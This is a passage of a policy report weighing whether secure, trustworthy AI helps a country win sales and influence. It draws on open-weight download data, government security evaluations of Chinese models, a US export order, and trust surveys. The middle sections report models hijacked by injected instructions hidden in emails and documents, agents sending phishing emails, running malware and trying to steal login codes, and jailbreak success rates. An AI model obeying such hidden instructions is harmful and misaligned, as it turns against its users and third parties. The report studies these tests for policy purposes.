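Critics reply that compliance takes money and time, and hurts small companies most because they have fewer sales to spread the cost over. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, made a similar case about European technology rules in his 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness. The decision to postpone the high-risk rules shows that European lawmakers took such concerns seriously. Until those rules apply, developers cannot win customers by pointing to a regulator that enforces them.

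Europe has lost ground in one part of the market, *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and adapt. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of these models, mainly on the platform Hugging Face. In January 2024, 58 per cent of new adaptations were based on a European model. By February 2026, Europe's share had fallen to 4 per cent and China's had reached 70 per cent.

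The high-risk rules cannot have caused this directly, because they did not apply in those two years. Developers may have held back in anticipation, but Lambert and Brand give a simpler explanation. They attribute the early lead entirely to two models by the French company Mistral, after which Meta, and then Alibaba and DeepSeek, released models that developers preferred. Downloads of European models still grew 2.5-fold in the year to March 2026, compared with 4.1-fold for American models and 11.9-fold for Chinese ones. These figures also leave out most of what the high-risk rules cover, such as a German company's sales of diagnostic software to hospitals.

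### Do buyers avoid models that are easier to attack?

If customers prefer AI that resists attack, models that do badly in security tests should lose sales. Chinese models are the best available case for checking this, because NIST's CAISI has been testing them since 2025.

CAISI's first evaluation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, in a simulated environment, AI agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to obey prompt injections as agents based on leading American models. Some of the agents that obeyed sent phishing emails or ran malware. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one task, DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal two-factor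 login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models.

When CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. But the American models were vulnerable to hijacking too. In a public contest that CAISI describes, attackers hijacked all 13 frontier models at least once.

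Most of CAISI's later evaluations contain much less about security. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for capability and censorship, and CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers how well another Moonshot model can carry out cyberattacks and reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them.

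The exception is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI hid malicious instructions in simulated emails, calendar events and documents to try to make each model carry out four malicious tasks. It chose from 31 publicly known attacks, using practice cases to find the best one for each model and situation. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used automated adaptive attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models.

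GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks that were not openly malicious and involved building a working attack on software. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its safeguards.

| Model | Resistance to attack | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (September 2025) | 12 times as likely to be hijacked as US models; answered 94% of malicious requests after a jailbreak, compared with 8% | Downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000% from January 2025 |
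| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | No hijacking or jailbreak results | After a month, 10% of DeepSeek R1's downloads at the same stage, and under 5% of gpt-oss's |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | No hijacking or jailbreak results | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Resisted all the public attacks; weaker than closed US models against tailored ones | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Safeguards did not prevent attempted cyberattacks; no hijacking results | Not reported |

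In its GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI left the American developers' extra filters on but ran the Chinese models without any, as a customer would who downloaded a model and added no filters. The tests therefore compared the products as customers would normally get them. A company that added its own filters to GLM-5.2 might get better results.

DeepSeek's 2025 models are the only ones for which CAISI reported both security and uptake. Their poor resistance to attack did not stop people from adopting them, and downloads grew by nearly 1,000 per cent, or almost 11-fold. But this growth came before CAISI published its results on 30 September 2025, so it does not show that users knew about the weaknesses and accepted them.

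Later downloads are harder to interpret. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese open-weight models led American ones by 23 million downloads in August 2025 and by 428 million the following March. But Alibaba's Qwen models account for about 82 per cent of the Chinese downloads, and CAISI's hijacking and jailbreak tests in 2025 did not cover Qwen. A later DeepSeek model, V3.2, attracted far fewer downloads than Lambert and Brand would expect for its size, while OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model attracted many more. This pattern is consistent with buyers heeding the warning, but differences in quality or ease of use could also explain it. Download counts are also a rough measure of use, because automated systems may fetch the same model repeatedly, and a large company may download it once and use it for years.

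Chinese developers have also gained users while disclosing little about safety. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 (3.6 per cent) of the 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine of the 31 had results available by the time of release. The companies may have run other tests without publishing the results, but customers could not have based their trust on those.

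### Why a cheaper model can win

American companies use Chinese models because the models cost less, are easy to customise and perform nearly as well as the best, according to a November report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. The committees' Republican chairmen see this as a threat. The committees' investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

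Chinese open-weight models typically cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading American models, according to Fortune (2026). The saving is smaller when the models are equally capable. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models, and so compared its cost with that of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

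A buyer may reasonably accept weaker security for a low enough price. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on an American model and could save $800,000 by switching to a Chinese one. If each successful hijacking costs the company $100,000, switching saves money if it causes fewer than eight extra hijackings a year. A company that uses the model only to summarise public documents may expect none, but one whose agents can make payments might expect many more, and a single bad hijacking could cost it far more than $100,000.

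This calculation leaves out harm to other people. If a hijacked agent leaks customers' records, the customers suffer much of the harm, so the company may buy less security than would be best for the country. A government could then have good reason to require secure AI even though its companies prefer something cheaper. That is an argument for regulation, but it does not show that secure AI sells better.

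Some buyers seem to trust Chinese models but not Chinese hosts. *China's cheap AI flood*, an analysis by the consultancy Sinolytics, describes Chinese models being used only through certified providers in the United States. This can keep data out of China, but the model is just as easy to hijack unless the provider adds defences. Sinolytics also cautions that OpenRouter, a service whose figures are often used to compare Chinese and American models, is most popular with independent developers and start-ups. Its figures may therefore not reflect what banks and grid companies choose.

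Governments could act on CAISI's results even if private companies ignored them. But according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the public record does not yet show how US agencies use those results when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure.

### When governments stop a sale

The House committees compare Chinese AI to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Huawei and ZTE lost business in the United States because the government distrusted them, although many of their customers had been content.

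On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two American AI models for security reasons. After partners of Anthropic reported ways to jailbreak its new models, the department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

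The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries or for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. The Commerce Department later let Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners and ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

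For those 18 days, doubts about resistance to attack kept two of America's most capable models off the world market. This is the most direct evidence that such resistance can affect exports, though it is a single case, and the government made the decision rather than customers. A developer with stronger safeguards might have avoided the order.

The order may also have given foreign customers a new reason for distrust. A hospital in an allied country could be satisfied that Claude was secure and still worry that the US government might cut off access overnight. No government can withdraw an open-weight model once the hospital has downloaded it, which may make Chinese open-weight models more attractive. But China is not necessarily a more dependable supplier of future models. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.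 It is unclear whether any of Anthropic's foreign customers changed supplier because of the order.

### Whom people abroad trust

Pew repeated its questions about regulators between February and May 2026, surveying 13,696 adults in 12 countries, most of them middle-income. The median share who trusted China to regulate AI effectively was 43 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the EU. China was the most trusted of the three in five countries, including Malaysia and Pakistan, and the United States only in the Philippines.

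The 2025 survey covered different countries, so this result does not mean that the EU lost its lead in a year. It does show that strict rules do not guarantee trust everywhere. If demand for AI grows fastest in middle-income countries, public opinion there may matter more to exporters than opinion in Europe.

People's answers partly reflect their general feelings about each power. In Peru, 57 per cent of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Knowledge of AI is also related to trust. In Sri Lanka, 76 per cent of people who had heard or read a lot about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 44 per cent of those who had heard or read less, though people who know little are often unsure. Few respondents are likely to have compared the actual rules or seen CAISI's test results, so a country could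 improve its AI considerably without changing these opinions, or lose trust because of an unrelated trade dispute.

Pew finished its interviews a month before the Commerce Department's order, so the survey cannot show whether the order damaged trust in the United States.

### Could a disaster cost a country its lead?

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan, Michaels and Withers call risk management a prerequisite for progress, because a catastrophic AI incident could turn the public against the technology. As an example, they say the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back for decades. They also argue that the United States could lose influence over international standards if it falls behind in managing risks. Neither argument depends on customers preferring safer products.

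A country could therefore gain from trustworthy AI by avoiding a disaster, even if no customer paid more for it. Sales figures would not show this gain, because nobody can count the accidents that did not happen. Surveys taken in ordinary times would also be a poor guide, since people who willingly use AI they distrust might stop after a catastrophe.

The nuclear comparison is ambiguous. Orders for new American reactors had already fallen sharply before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Chernobyl also damaged the industry far outside the Soviet Union. Italy closed its reactors after Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987. An AI catastrophe in one country could similarly turn people against AI everywhere. Careful risk management at home would not prevent that, and if every country suffered equally, none would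 fall behind.

Egan and colleagues want the government to monitor new risks, prepare policies and practise responding to incidents, so that it does not have to resort to blunt restrictions. The June order illustrates their concern. A government with a plan for reported jailbreaks might have restricted the most dangerous uses and left ordinary customers alone. But it might still have decided that a complete shutdown was the only safe choice until it understood the problem.

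### What nobody has measured

The US government's strategy has produced little evidence on this question so far. The Wilson Center checked the 103 recommendations in the White House's AI Action Plan against the public record up to 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly implemented 54 and was still working on nine. The Center could not verify progress on the other 33. Most of the evidence was documents and new programmes, such as guidance and calls for proposals. For example, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export programme but had not publicly named the export packages it would give priority. The audit tracked the government's actions and did not measure whether they led anyone to trust or buy more American AI.

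America's lead in building the most capable models has likely causes other than users' trust. According to Egan and colleagues, the United States has 74.4 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and private investment in AI there reached $109.1 billion in 2024, almost 12 times the figure for China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says China may lag by up to nine months. Ahmed attributes the pressure on Chinese developers to export controls, the state of their chip technology and a crackdown on *distillation*, the training of a model on a rival's outputs.

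No study has measured how much a country's AI exports change when its models become more explainable, transparent or resistant to attack while their price and capability stay the same. The effect on domestic productivity is also unknown, because the Korean and European rules either have not applied for long enough to measure it or do not apply yet. Military advantage is even harder to study from outside, because armed forces keep most of the evidence secret.

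A lasting advantage would also depend on rivals not catching up. Much of the research on interpretability and security is public, so a Chinese or European company may be able to use an American method as soon as it appears. Nobody has measured how much of the benefit stays in the country that paid for the research.
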